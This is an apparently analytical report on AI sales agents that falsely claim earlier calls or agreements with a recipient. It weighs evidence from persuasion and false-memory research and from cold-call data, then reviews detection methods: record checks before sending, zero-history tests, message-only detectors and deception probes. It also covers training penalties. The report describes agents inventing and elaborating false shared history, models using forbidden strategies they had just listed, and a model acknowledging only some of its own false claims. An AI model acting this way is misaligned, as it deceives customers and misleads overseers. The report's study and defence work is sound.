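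A claimed agreement, such as "You approved the trial last quarter", relies on people's wish to be consistent instead of on liking. Psychologists have studied this mostly through the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone asks for a small favour and later for a larger one. A common explanation is that people who have done the small favour come to see themselves as helpful and then act that way. Cialdini and Goldstein cite an analysis of thirty years of such experiments, in which the technique worked better if people had carried out the first request or at least tried to.

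Dana has not carried out anything, so the explanation applies to her only if she accepts that she approved the trial. Even then, people differ. In one experiment that Cialdini and Goldstein describe, people who had scored low on a measure of how much they value consistency were less likely to agree after being reminded of how helpful they had been. The AI recipient that gave in to reminders in Boots's test had actually agreed to something, unlike Dana.

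### Ten successful calls in a hundred

The only figures on hinting at acquaintance in actual selling come from Gong, a company that sells software for recording and analysing sales calls. *Proven cold call opening lines that work* (Orlob, 2018) covers 90,380 cold calls, all of which Orlob describes as first interactions. Calls that opened with "How have you been?" led to a meeting 10.01% of the time, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. Orlob concedes that the question "may sound like you've met before" but says it doesn't automatically imply that. He credits its success to surprise, which he calls a "pattern interrupt".

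Gong studied the subject again with data from more than 300 million calls. *The best and worst cold call openers* (Farrokh, 2024) compares four openings, none of which is "How have you been?"

| Opening | Success rate, 2018 | Success rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Did I catch you at a bad time?" | 0.9% | 2.15% |
| "How are you?" (2018) or "How's your day going?" (2024) | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| "How have you been?" | 10.01% | – |
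| Admitting that this is a cold call and asking for a moment to explain | – | 11.18% |
| Mentioning work with similar companies, then asking whether the person has "heard our name tossed around" | – | 11.24% |

The last opening creates familiarity through other people. Farrokh says it should feel "like you're calling a referral" and that its goal is to make people forget they are on a cold call. It needs no lie if the seller does work with those companies. Most people, according to Farrokh, answer that they haven't heard the name. The openly honest opening did almost exactly as well, with a gap of 0.06 percentage points, or six meetings in 10,000 calls.

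These figures are correlational. Nobody assigned the openings at random, so differences between callers, customers and products could explain the results as well as the wording can. If the wording did cause the results, an operator could replace the line about March with "We have not spoken before" and a polite request for thirty seconds, and expect to lose nothing.

Differences in skill among salespeople could produce Gong's result almost exactly, even if asking "How have you been?" had no effect. Suppose that, whatever they say first, skilled salespeople book meetings on 12% of their calls and everyone else on 1%, and that the skilled ones make 5% of all calls. The overall success rate is then about 1.5%. If skilled salespeople also make 80% of the calls that open with the question, those calls will succeed 9.8% of the time. This requires a very lopsided pattern of use, which is a reason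 to think that the words may account for part of the gap, but the published figures can't show how much.

The baseline is also a problem, because in 2024 all four openings beat it, including the one Farrokh considers the worst. Perhaps the baseline includes many calls in which the person hung up before the caller could finish a greeting, which would make any complete greeting look effective. Comparing the openings with one another therefore makes more sense. Calls that began with "How are you?", which suggests no shared past, succeeded 5.2% of the time. So at most about half of the 10.01% could be due to the hint of a shared past in "How have you been?", and the real share may be smaller.

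The results may also not last. "Did I catch you at a bad time?" went from 40% below the baseline in 2018 to slightly above it in 2024, and Orlob says that opening lines lose their effect over time. If "How have you been?" worked by surprising people, it should have stopped working as more salespeople read his article, and AI agents that send it to millions of people would make it stop working even sooner. Both articles also promote Gong's software, and the second promotes Farrokh's book. A vendor has more reason to publish a striking opening line than a dull one, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

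### Remembering a call that never happened

Dana might comply because she comes to believe the call happened. Memory researchers have shown that people can accept quite elaborate false accounts of their own lives. In the best-known experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) gave 24 people short descriptions of four childhood events, drawn up with help from a relative. Three were real, and the fourth was a false story about the person getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. After two follow-up interviews, six of the 24 still said they remembered at least part of the false event. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people in 2023 and classed 35% as having formed a false memory.

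A chatbot can distort memory too. Samantha Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a short video of an armed robbery, then asked some of them questions, five of which contained false suggestions. One group answered on a form, while another talked to a language model chatbot that agreed with their mistakes and elaborated on them. People who talked to the chatbot formed about 1.7 times as many false memories as those who used the form, and more than three times as many as a group that got no misleading questions. They were misled by roughly 36% of the false suggestions.

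These results don't show that a third of purchasing managers would remember a call in March that never happened. In the shopping mall experiments, researchers with no apparent reason to lie told participants that their own family had described the event, and participants tried to recall it several times, whereas Dana gets one sentence from a seller. Chan's witnesses had seen a robbery, so the chatbot only had to alter the details, but the sales agent has to invent the whole event.

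On the other hand, forgetting a sales call is far less remarkable than forgetting a childhood scare. A customer can also make a booking without remembering the call or believing it happened. She may think "I suppose I must have", or privately doubt the story but answer anyway because a challenge would be awkward. Memory experiments count people who say they remember or believe something, so their percentages could be too high or too low as a guide to how many people would go along with the claim.

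The chatbot result is most relevant to what happens after the first email. Suppose Dana replies that she doesn't recall the call, and the agent answers that she had just returned from leave and was worried about a licence renewal. The agent is then doing roughly what Chan's chatbot did, adding detail to a falsehood over several turns. Agents are well suited to this because they can answer at once and draw the details from her replies. Nobody seems to have tested whether this can convince someone who at first doubts that the earlier conversation took place.

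### Persuasion by volume of facts

AI agents can persuade people very well without pretending to know them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or a model, and rated it again. The models moved participants' ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

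The researchers then held the models to the debaters' message length and speed, about 50 words at a time after a wait of about a minute and a half. The models no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching, and their checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% when only accurate claims were counted. Human persuaders relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations, but did no better in those than persuaders who relied on facts.

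The same held when money was at stake. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, and it asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers who knew the charity well. A fundraising agent that can do this has little need to claim falsely that someone donated last year.

If people are persuaded by the amount of information they receive, an agent could earn more reward by adding another argument than by falsely claiming a shared history. That would weaken the case that training for persuasion produces such claims, at least in long conversations. The training could still produce other lies, since inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

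However, the experiments didn't vary how familiar the persuader seemed, so they cannot show that familiarity adds nothing. The evidence for the role of information is also partly correlational, and slowing the models down made people feel less understood as well as less informed. More importantly, the participants were paid to talk. Dana's main decision is whether to answer at all, and she will make it before the agent can give her 37 facts. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. A claim about a call in March might be useful because it gets the agent those 14 minutes.

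The researchers also note that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. They think AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. If a real relationship makes persuasion that much more effective, an agent has something to gain by faking one. None of this research shows how much of the benefit remains when the relationship is fake.

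### The cost of being caught

Laboratory experiments probably overstate how much a false claim helps a business, because participants make their choice before they learn of the deception. In the birthday experiment, nobody learned partway through the essay that the other woman was born in a different month. Dana may well check her call log after booking the demonstration, and could discover the deception before she attends.

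Indirect evidence suggests that suspicion weakens claims of acquaintance. Cialdini and Goldstein discuss the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes an excessive request, accepts a refusal and then asks for less. It works less well on people who have reason to think that the concession is a sales device. A claimed acquaintance seems at least as vulnerable, since it works only if the recipient believes it. Jiang and colleagues found that the effect of a shared birthday or birthplace depended on how the salesperson behaved and on whether the customer could expect a longer relationship. Most business software is sold on the expectation of a long relationship, so the result from a single encounter may not apply to those sales.

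At the illustrative booking rates, 1,000 emails bring 140 bookings with the false call and 100 with the honest opening. If more than 40 of the 140 people (about 29%) find out and cancel, the seller gets fewer demonstrations than honesty would have brought. This leaves out complaints, legal trouble, and people who never booked but now distrust the company. A seller who wants Dana's business for ten years should worry about those harms, but a fraudster who wants one payment need not. They also don't affect an agent's reward if it arrives at the moment of booking. So a company's own training can encourage the tactic even when it harms the company.

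### An experiment with three emails

In a simple, direct test, a researcher would recruit purchasing managers at different companies and randomly send each one of the three openings that Dana might get: "We have not spoken before", "Following up on our call in March", or "How have you been?". The rest of the email would be identical. All three emails should mention a quote or none should, because "when you asked for a quote" gives Dana a reason to reply in addition to a false claim of shared history. Gong's 2018 data suggest that giving a reason could affect the results, since calls in which the seller stated a reason for calling succeeded 2.1 times as often as the baseline.

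The researcher, not the agent, has to choose the opening. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment with looser instructions, which allowed a model to lie, told it to build rapport, and gave it a few minutes to persuade a participant to choose a particular answer. A model with those instructions might invent an earlier conversation, but researchers couldn't separate the effect of that lie from the effects of its other lies and its charm.

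The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference. For two groups with booking rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Using 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 10% to 14%, the sum in brackets is 0.09 + 0.1204 = 0.2104. Dividing this by 0.04² (0.0016) gives 131.5, and multiplying by 7.84, the square of 1.96 + 0.84, gives about 1,030 people per opening. A test of three openings needs roughly 3,100 people.

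| Comparison | Booking rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Gong's baseline and "How have you been?" | 1.5% and 10.01% | About 115 |
| Honest opening and false call | 10% and 14% | About 1,030 |
| Honest opening and hint | 10% and 13% | About 1,770 |
| Hint and false call | 13% and 14% | About 18,300 |

If Gong's gap were due to the question, a sales team could confirm it in a week or two by flipping a coin before each of a few hundred calls to decide whether to ask it. The hardest comparison is between an outright lie and a deniable hint, but it is also one of the most useful. If the hint works nearly as well, a ban on false statements would do little to protect people like Dana, because sellers would lose little by switching to hints.

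The researcher should measure trust as well as bookings. Two weeks later, everyone who got an email should be asked how far they trust the sender, including those who ignored it. Surveying only the people who booked could skew the comparison, since the false claim of a March call may have persuaded some who would have ignored an honest email. If 30% answer, each group of 1,030 yields about 310 replies, which is enough to detect a difference of about a third of a point on a typical seven-point scale. The researcher would then tell participants the truth and ask again. The drop in trust among people who had read about the March call would be a first estimate of how much trust is lost when people learn that such a claim was false.

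A fourth group could have a real earlier conversation with the sales agent. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment that could be adapted for this, in which some participants had a five-turn casual chat with an AI agent before a second agent joined and began to persuade them. Here, the sales agent itself would have the chat and could later refer to it truthfully. If a real chat raised bookings and a false claim of one did not, that would suggest that people respond to actual acquaintance rather than to the claim alone.

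The main obstacle to the experiment is consent. The researcher can't send thousands of false claims to people who never agreed to take part, and misleading subject lines would also raise legal problems. Purchasing managers could agree in advance to receive test emails at some point over several months, without knowing which emails were tests. They would probably read their email a little more suspiciously, so the experiment would tend to understate the effect of a claimed acquaintance.

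Running the same test on language models that play purchasing managers would avoid this problem. It would show whether simulated customers reward the claim about March, and therefore whether an agent trained on them would learn to make it. It would not show how people react.

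## Can false claims of shared history be detected?

A false claim about an earlier phone call is easier to check than most lies in a sales email. If an agent tells a buyer that the seller's software will cut her costs by a fifth, nobody can be sure until she has used it for a year. But a claim that someone at the seller's firm called her in March is about a single past event, and a real call usually leaves traces, such as an entry in the phone system, a calendar invitation or a note in the sales database.

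The operator holds most of those traces, while Dana often has little more than her memory. An honest operator can therefore stop most false claims before anyone reads them. A fraudster could do the same but has no reason to, so recipients also need ways to protect themselves.

Sometimes each side can check only part of a claim. In Claude World's version of the vending-machine email, the supplier could have checked the claimed 500 units a month against its own sales ledger, but only the agent's side had a list of the agent's orders from the supplier's competitors.

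### A check before sending

An operator can put a check between the agent and its outbox. Suppose the agent has drafted the line "Following up on our call in March, when you asked for a quote." The check would have four steps:

1. A judge model lists every statement in the draft about past dealings between the two sides. This draft contains two, that a call took place in March and that Dana asked for a quote.
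2. Ordinary software looks up Dana in the contact record. It searches the whole firm's contacts, because a call from a human colleague would make the claim true.
3. The judge model compares each statement with the entries it finds, by person, date, channel and content. If the only entry is a newsletter sent to Dana on 12 March, the person and date match but the channel doesn't.
4. If a statement has no match, the software blocks the email, rewrites it without the claim, or asks a salesperson whether the call took place.

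How well a judge model detects fabrications depends heavily on its instructions. Wei and colleagues found that a judge could not reliably identify fabrications in their courtroom game when they simply asked it to look for them. It did better when they gave it a numbered list of the real evidence and had it sort the prosecutor's statements into three groups: statements that used a numbered item, specific new facts that matched no item, and other unsupported statements, such as opinions and inferences. When human reviewers checked its verdicts on all 11 improper strategies, Cohen's kappa was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

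A contact record can serve as the numbered list, and for one recipient it will usually be short. Wei and colleagues told their judge not to count doubtful cases as fabrications, which is sensible for a researcher who wants a cautious count. The operator's judge should instead flag such cases, because a seller loses very little by deleting a doubtful phrase from an email.

Rewriting is the best default for the same reason. Dana can read about the software without the line about March. The new draft should go through the check again, since the model that rewrites it could introduce another false claim. When the draft claims an agreement, such as "You approved the trial last quarter", asking a person is better than rewriting. If Dana did approve a trial, she may need the reminder, and if she didn't, somebody should find out why the agent claimed she had.

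A hint of shared history, such as "How have you been?", would pass all four steps, so the operator could forbid such hints when the record shows no earlier contact with the recipient. An error in the record would do little harm, because the agent would only leave out a pleasantry when writing to a past customer.

The reliability of checking an agent's claims against records also depends on who writes the records. In the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, a customer-relationship system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. If an agent fills in such a system itself, false claims it has recorded there can pass the check, so the operator should compare claims only with entries that the phone, email and payment systems created automatically.

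### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose the seller's agent drafts 3,000 messages that mention earlier contact, and in 150 of them the contact never happened. The other 2,850 are true, but the record is missing 5% of those contacts, perhaps because salespeople forgot to log them. A check against the record flags all 150 false messages and about 143 true ones, so only 51% of its 293 flags are correct.

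More complete records change this a great deal.

| True contacts missing from the record | True messages flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 570 | 720 | 21% |
| 5% | 143 | 293 | 51% |
| 1% | 29 | 179 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 153 | 98% |

In general, if *f* is the share of claims that are false and *m* is the share of true contacts missing from the record,

share of flags that are right = f ÷ [f + m(1 − f)].

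When *f* and *m* are small and equal, about half the flags are right. A more honest agent lowers that share. If the agent drafted only 15 false messages instead of 150, the check would still flag about 149 true ones, and only 9% of its flags would be right. Staff who find that nine flags in ten are mistaken will probably start approving flagged messages without looking. The operator therefore has to keep improving the record as the agent becomes more honest.

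Whether 143 mistaken flags are a problem depends on how the operator handles flagged messages. If the software blocks them all, 143 real contacts don't get an email. If a salesperson checks each one and takes two minutes, the 293 flags take about ten hours. If the software rewrites them, 143 people get a slightly less personal email.

The firm's records are also probably more complete for some kinds of contact than for others. A phone system logs calls automatically, but people log a conference chat only if they remember to. A claimed call with no entry is therefore much more suspicious than a claimed chat with no entry. An operator could automatically rewrite claims about unlogged calls and ask a salesperson about claims of unlogged chats.

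It is optimistic to assume that the check catches all 150 false messages. If the seller rang one of Dana's colleagues in March, and the software accepts a match with anyone at her company, the false claim that it rang Dana will pass. Suppose this looser matching cuts the mistaken flags from 143 to 60 but lets 30 false messages through. The share of flags that are right would rise from about half to two thirds, but 30 people would get a false claim that the stricter check would have stopped.

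### A test in which every claim is false

Before an agent writes to any customers, a company can use a zero-history test to measure how often the agent invents a shared past. The agent and the recipients in the test have never had contact, so every claim of earlier contact is false, and no missing record can make a true claim look false.

To build a test for false claims of shared history, a tester invents several hundred purchasing managers at fictional firms and gives the agent its usual tools and sales instructions. The contact record contains no dealings with any of these managers. The test requires few resources because the tester can score the agent's first email without simulating a reply.

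*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) is the closest published model for the scoring. The researchers had AI agents try to influence one another in settings such as reviewing code and scheduling meetings, and counted a claim as false if the scenario's documents contradicted it. In three of the settings, false claims appeared in 3.5% of baseline conversations and in 57% of conversations where agents were told to persuade but forbidden to fabricate.

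Some of that increase may come from longer conversations. Baseline conversations ended at the other agent's first decision, while agents told to persuade could continue after a rejection, which gave them more chances to say something false. A zero-history test should compare equal numbers of messages. The scoring also missed some unsupported claims. In the code reviews, agents made claims about how the software would run that they had no way of verifying, but these weren't counted because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. The tester should therefore state in writing that there was no prior contact of any kind. Otherwise, a judge model might treat "our chat in Chicago" as unconfirmed rather than false.

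The tester should report the share of emails with an explicit claim separately from the share with a hint, and break down the explicit claims by form, such as an earlier call or an earlier agreement. Hints need a comparison group of old customers, because an agent that writes "How have you been?" to them as often as to strangers is probably just using a stock greeting.

The last number is how often the agent keeps up a claim after a challenge. To measure this, every recipient sends the same scripted reply, "I don't remember speaking to you. When was this?" The agent may withdraw the claim, repeat it, or add details such as a date and a topic. Adding details is the most worrying response because it gives Dana more reason to doubt her own memory.

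By changing one thing at a time, the tester can also learn where the claims come from.

| Change to the basic test | What an increase in false claims would suggest |
|---|---|
| The instructions tell the agent to write as if to an existing contact | The agent follows directions to deceive |
| The agent gets a demanding booking target | The claims serve a persuasive aim |
| A copy of the model from after persuasion training replaces one from before it | Training made the claims more common |
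| The context window also holds a long log of calls to other customers | The agent confuses one customer with another |

An agent's booking target is not enough to show that training produced its habit of falsely claiming shared history, because the model might have learned from ordinary sales emails that such claims go with selling. Showing this requires comparing copies of the model from before and after training, and usually only the developer has both.

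One more variation would help to separate lies from memory errors. In half the emails, the agent would offer a discount for new customers only, so a claim of earlier business would undermine the offer. An agent that invents past dealings to persuade people should mostly stop when doing so would lose the sale, whereas an agent that misremembers should make the same mistake with either offer.

A test must be fairly large to show that false claims are rare. If an agent makes no false claims in *n* independent emails, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 emails with no false claims, the rate could still be 1%, or 1,000 false claims a year for a seller that sends 100,000 emails annually. To detect a rise from 1% to 3% between two versions of the test, a tester needs about 760 emails for each version.

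Agents may also behave differently if they notice they are being tested. Smith and colleagues gave their agents neutral job titles but did not otherwise control for this. An agent that can search the web can easily tell that a firm with no website is fictional, so the tester may have to build websites or switch off the search tool.

A zero-history test also cannot measure how much an agent exaggerates real dealings. Testers could easily add one real contact with each recipient, such as an email the recipient never answered, and count how often the agent describes it as a conversation.

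### Detectors that read only the messages

An email provider or phone company that wants to protect Dana usually has no access to the seller's records. It could run software that looks for deception in the messages, but false claims of shared history are very hard to detect this way, because an honest salesperson who did call Dana in March would write the same sentence. Researchers have tested such software on manipulation and fraud in general, and the error rates they found may not apply to this tactic.

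*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested a method called intent-aware prompting. A language model first summarises what each speaker is trying to achieve, then uses the summaries to decide whether one is manipulating the other. The conversations were between AI assistants and simulated users making decisions about matters such as savings or a job abroad. Some of the assistants had instructions to steer users against their own goals.

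When asked for a yes or no answer, the detector missed 73% of the malicious assistants. The paper's abstract reports zero false positives, but its results list 15, about 0.2% of the harmless conversations. The researchers then had the detector score each conversation from 0 to 10 and set the cut-off at 2. This reduced the misses to 20% but raised the false positives to 129, about 2%. Nearly half of these came from conversations about whether to report wrongdoing at work, where an honest adviser also has to talk about risks. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on this set of conversations, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

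Assistants that planned their strategy in advance were better at manipulating users and harder to catch. They got lower manipulation scores, yet in the longer conversations simulated users accepted their advice 36% of the time, compared with 6% for assistants that didn't plan. One plan included a step to "subtly remind the user of previous statements or decisions". If those statements came from an earlier conversation, a detector that reads only the current one cannot tell whether the user ever made them.

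A detector has more evidence in a long exchange, because a liar may contradict an earlier message. In *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated manager. GPT-5 then audited every step with access to the full history. It flagged 21% of interactions with Claude Sonnet 4 as deceptive and 79% of those with an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. The rates for nine other models fell in between. In one case the auditor could catch, a model attributed "33% churn" (lost customers) to a particular cause and cited a document that did not contain the figure.

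These percentages measure how often the auditor flagged deception, not how often it was right. The auditor was also instructed to flag a statement only if the agent plausibly meant to mislead for advantage, so it might have excused an honest memory error. In Dana's case, full-history auditing would catch an agent that says a call took place in March and later says April, but it would miss an agent whose false account stays consistent.

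Detectors do best on frauds that follow a familiar script. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 571 real Korean phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. It trained small language models to recognise the scam partway through the call and predict what the caller would say next. The harmless examples were conversations in which a real police officer summoned someone. The best model classified 98% of cases correctly.

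Kim and colleagues report errors as shares of all cases, and about half the cases were harmless. The three commercial models without the special training had an average false-alarm figure of 0.24, so on average they flagged roughly half of the harmless calls.

| Detector | Malicious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues, yes or no | 73% | 0.2% |
| Pi and colleagues, score from 0 to 10 | 20% | 2% |
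| Kim and colleagues, best trained model | About 2% | About 2% |
| Kim and colleagues, average of three commercial models | Almost none | About 48% |

Even the best of these would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, because most calls are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 calls were scams, the trained model would catch about 98 but also flag about 198 harmless calls, so only a third of its flags would be right. The commercial models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old, and current models may do much better.

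Another approach is to look at what the user asks for. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested a filter for agents that people might use to manipulate someone close to them. Half of the 110 test requests came from would-be manipulators and half from people who feared someone was manipulating them. A judge model scored each answer the agent gave, and the filter replaced risky ones with a refusal. Without the filter, the agent gave harmful help in 39 of the 110 cases. A general safety instruction reduced this to 34, and the filter reduced it to 0.

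The count of zero harmful answers after filtering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge model decided what to block and counted the harmful answers that remained. A second judge model also found none. In the main test, the filter was also given labels showing which requests came from manipulators. Without those labels, it still stopped all the harmful answers, but it also blocked an answer to a person who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that nobody else understood them. Human reviewers agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

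A similar filter could refuse a seller who asks for an email that pretends to follow up on a call, while still helping Dana when she pastes in that email and asks whether it is a trick. It would work best when a person asks for the lie. It would do less to stop an agent that makes up the March call on its own, because nothing in the seller's request would look suspicious.

### Reading the model's internal activity

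The operator can also try to find out whether the agent knew that its claim was false by asking it, but the answers are unreliable. Smith and colleagues instructed agents to deceive and afterwards asked them whether they had said anything they believed to be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged all its false claims, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged 18% of its own. Claude may not have recognised the rest as false, or it may not have been willing to admit to them.

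Researchers have therefore tried to detect deception from the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes, called activations. A common tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

The researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is high on deceptive example texts and low on honest ones. They then apply the same probe to new text.

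*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether linear probes could detect deception by Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as hiding insider trading. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary, unrelated chats, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still concluded that such probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

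A probe of this kind looks for signs that the model is deceiving someone. If the agent has confused Dana with another customer and treats the March call as a fact, its false claim could get the same low score as a true one. The probe is most useful when combined with the contact record.

| | High deception score | Low deception score |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains the call | False alarm, or a lie about something else | Probably true |
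| The record does not contain the call | Probably a lie | Memory error, missing entry, or a lie the probe missed |

This combination could help an operator choose a remedy. If most unmatched claims have low scores, the operator should first look for faulty summaries and missing records. If most have high scores, it should look at the agent's instructions and training.

Training for persuasion could make probes less reliable. The prosecutors in the courtroom game became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so any internal signal that distinguishes their false claims from true ones may have faded too. Nobody appears to have tested this, or to have tried a probe on invented earlier contact. A probe trained on role-play might also react to a sales agent's assigned name and personality instead of to its lies. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which Dana never has and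 which a seller that rents a model from a large provider usually lacks.

### What the recipient can ask for

Dana can begin by asking for details that a real call would have produced, such as who rang whom, on what date, and from which number. She should let the seller supply the answers, because if she asks "Was that when I was comparing licence prices?", an agent can agree and build on it.

Dana then needs to check the answers against records the seller does not control. Her company's phone log is better evidence than a call summary from the agent, because the agent could have written the summary just before sending it. Email is easier to check, because a genuine reply normally carries a hidden reference to the message it answers, and her email system can search her mailbox for that message. Typing "Re:" in the subject line does not create this reference. If the search finds nothing, the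 reply could still be genuine, because she may have deleted the original.

The agent may try to prove the acquaintance by mentioning facts about her. Facts that anyone can find online are worthless for this purpose. In terms of odds,

new odds that the call happened = old odds × (chance of hearing the detail if it happened ÷ chance of hearing it if it did not).

Suppose Dana thinks the earlier call is as likely as not to have happened, so the odds are 1 to 1. The agent then mentions her firm's second office, which was in the news. If an agent that really called before and one that only searched the web are equally likely to mention the office, the odds stay at 1 to 1. If the agent with no real history is twice as likely to mention it, because it has nothing else to talk about, the odds that the call happened fall to 1 to 2, and the detail should make Dana more suspicious.

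A detail that only a participant would know is much better evidence. Suppose Dana told a caller she needed 140 licences and never wrote it down. If someone who took part in the call has a 30% chance of mentioning the number and a stranger has a 0.3% chance of guessing it, hearing the number raises the odds that the person took part to 100 to 1. But that holds only if the number stayed private, and a criminal who has broken into a mailbox can quote private details accurately.

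Few people will do this for every sales email, so a prompt from software would help. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 98 people listened to a scripted call from a supposed prosecutor, knowing that it might be a scam. Some got no warning, some got one warning when the caller asked for financial information, and some got AI predictions of the caller's next lines throughout. By the end, average suspicion was 4.43 without a warning, 5.63 with one, and 5.73 with the predictions. The single warning raised suspicion almost as much as the continuous predictions, although the study didn't measure whether people would have hung up. An email program could show Dana a notice such as "You have never exchanged messages with this sender" next to the line about March.

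If Dana's company has its own purchasing agent, that agent can search years of emails, calls and orders in seconds, but it has to do so before it believes the claim. Smith and colleagues found that AI recipients handled open threats better than false claims. When recipients rejected a request after a threat, they identified the pressure in 80% of cases. When agents were told to deceive, recipients approved 43% of requests in conversations with a false claim and 27% in conversations without one, though the researchers did not assign the false claims at random. In the scheduling task, agents told to deceive got the meeting time they wanted in 69.7% of runs, compared with 2.7% at baseline.

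Telling a purchasing agent to be sceptical is therefore probably not enough. Its software should treat any claimed call or approval as unproven until it finds a record of it in Dana's own files, and should refuse to place an order that depends on an unproven one. When agents make an agreement, the two sides could also exchange a digitally signed receipt, which the seller would have to produce later. The receipt would show what Dana's side had agreed to, so it would also expose a seller who claimed that a trial was a year's contract. It would not help against a criminal who had stolen the receipts along with the seller's other files, so Dana should still confirm any change of bank details by ringing a number she already has.

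## Can models be trained to persuade without them?

An operator that can recognise false claims of shared history can delete them from emails, and can also train the agent to stop writing them by lowering the reward whenever one appears. It is debatable how much this would reduce bookings and whether it would end the deception.

The hopeful view is that a model can be honest and lose little persuasiveness. The models that out-argued elite debaters won largely by supplying facts, and some honest strategies in the courtroom game were also associated with higher reward, so training would only have to steer a model towards such strategies. The doubtful view is that lies earn reward because they persuade people. Penalizing them would then make the agent somewhat less persuasive, and it would keep whatever part of the tactic the penalty missed. Dana, for example, would get fewer emails that mention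 a call in March and more that ask how she has been, implying past contact without claiming it.

Two training experiments offer some support for each view. Both studied deception in general, without singling out claims of earlier contact.

### Guidance, examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies on the prosecutors from their courtroom game, using the stubborn juror. The easiest to apply was guidance, a set of instructions that defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones and told the model to argue only from the evidence it had.

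The researchers then added a step before RL in which the prosecutor imitated games free of improper strategies. Either the prosecutor model itself or the stronger GPT-5.4-mini played 200 of the training cases, and a judge model removed every game that contained an improper strategy. This left 614 games from each source.

Both remedies helped at first, but the models soon went back to improper strategies during 100 steps of RL with the outcome-only reward. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used these strategies less than the rest. In some games, a model noted in its written reasoning which strategies were forbidden but used them anyway when speaking to the juror.

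The sales example suggests why. Clean examples lower the share of bad emails at the start, but training on the reward then multiplies whatever is left. If clean examples cut the false claim of a March call by 45%, from 1% of emails to 0.55%, training on bookings alone would still raise it to about 20%, compared with 32% without the examples.

A penalty changes the reward itself. Wei and colleagues kept the change in the juror's belief and the small bonus for correct formatting, and subtracted 0.3 for each kind of improper strategy that the judge model found in a game:

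reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of improper strategies used.

The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so a prosecutor can gain at most 0.9, and using three improper strategies cancels that gain. The table lists the changes for Qwen3-4B first and the larger Qwen3-8B second.

| Remedy | When measured | Improper strategies per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
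|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before RL | −6.2%, −13.8% | – |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | Before RL | −19.2%, −27.2% | – |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before RL | −45.1%, −16.4% | – |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

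The last two rows best support the hopeful view. Misconduct fell by more than half while persuasion still improved. With all three remedies together, the small prosecutors struck about the same balance between persuasion and misconduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did in the same game. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed the same pattern.

One reason for doubt is how much persuasion was lost under the penalty. Outcome-only training had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, though with simpler instructions, so the comparison is rough. Part of the lost persuasion had no real value, because the juror took all evidence as true and so rewarded lies more than customers who check would. The rest looks like a lack of skill, as Wei and colleagues think the penalised models did not explore enough to find honest strategies that worked. That fits the larger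 model's gain of 48.5% once it had seen a stronger model argue honestly.

The researchers sort the 11 improper strategies into coercive ones, such as threats or telling the juror what probability to believe, and distortive ones, such as false information and misrepresented evidence. Most of the reduction in misconduct was in the coercive strategies. This matters for Dana because a false claim of shared history is a distortion, and the penalty reduced distortions less.

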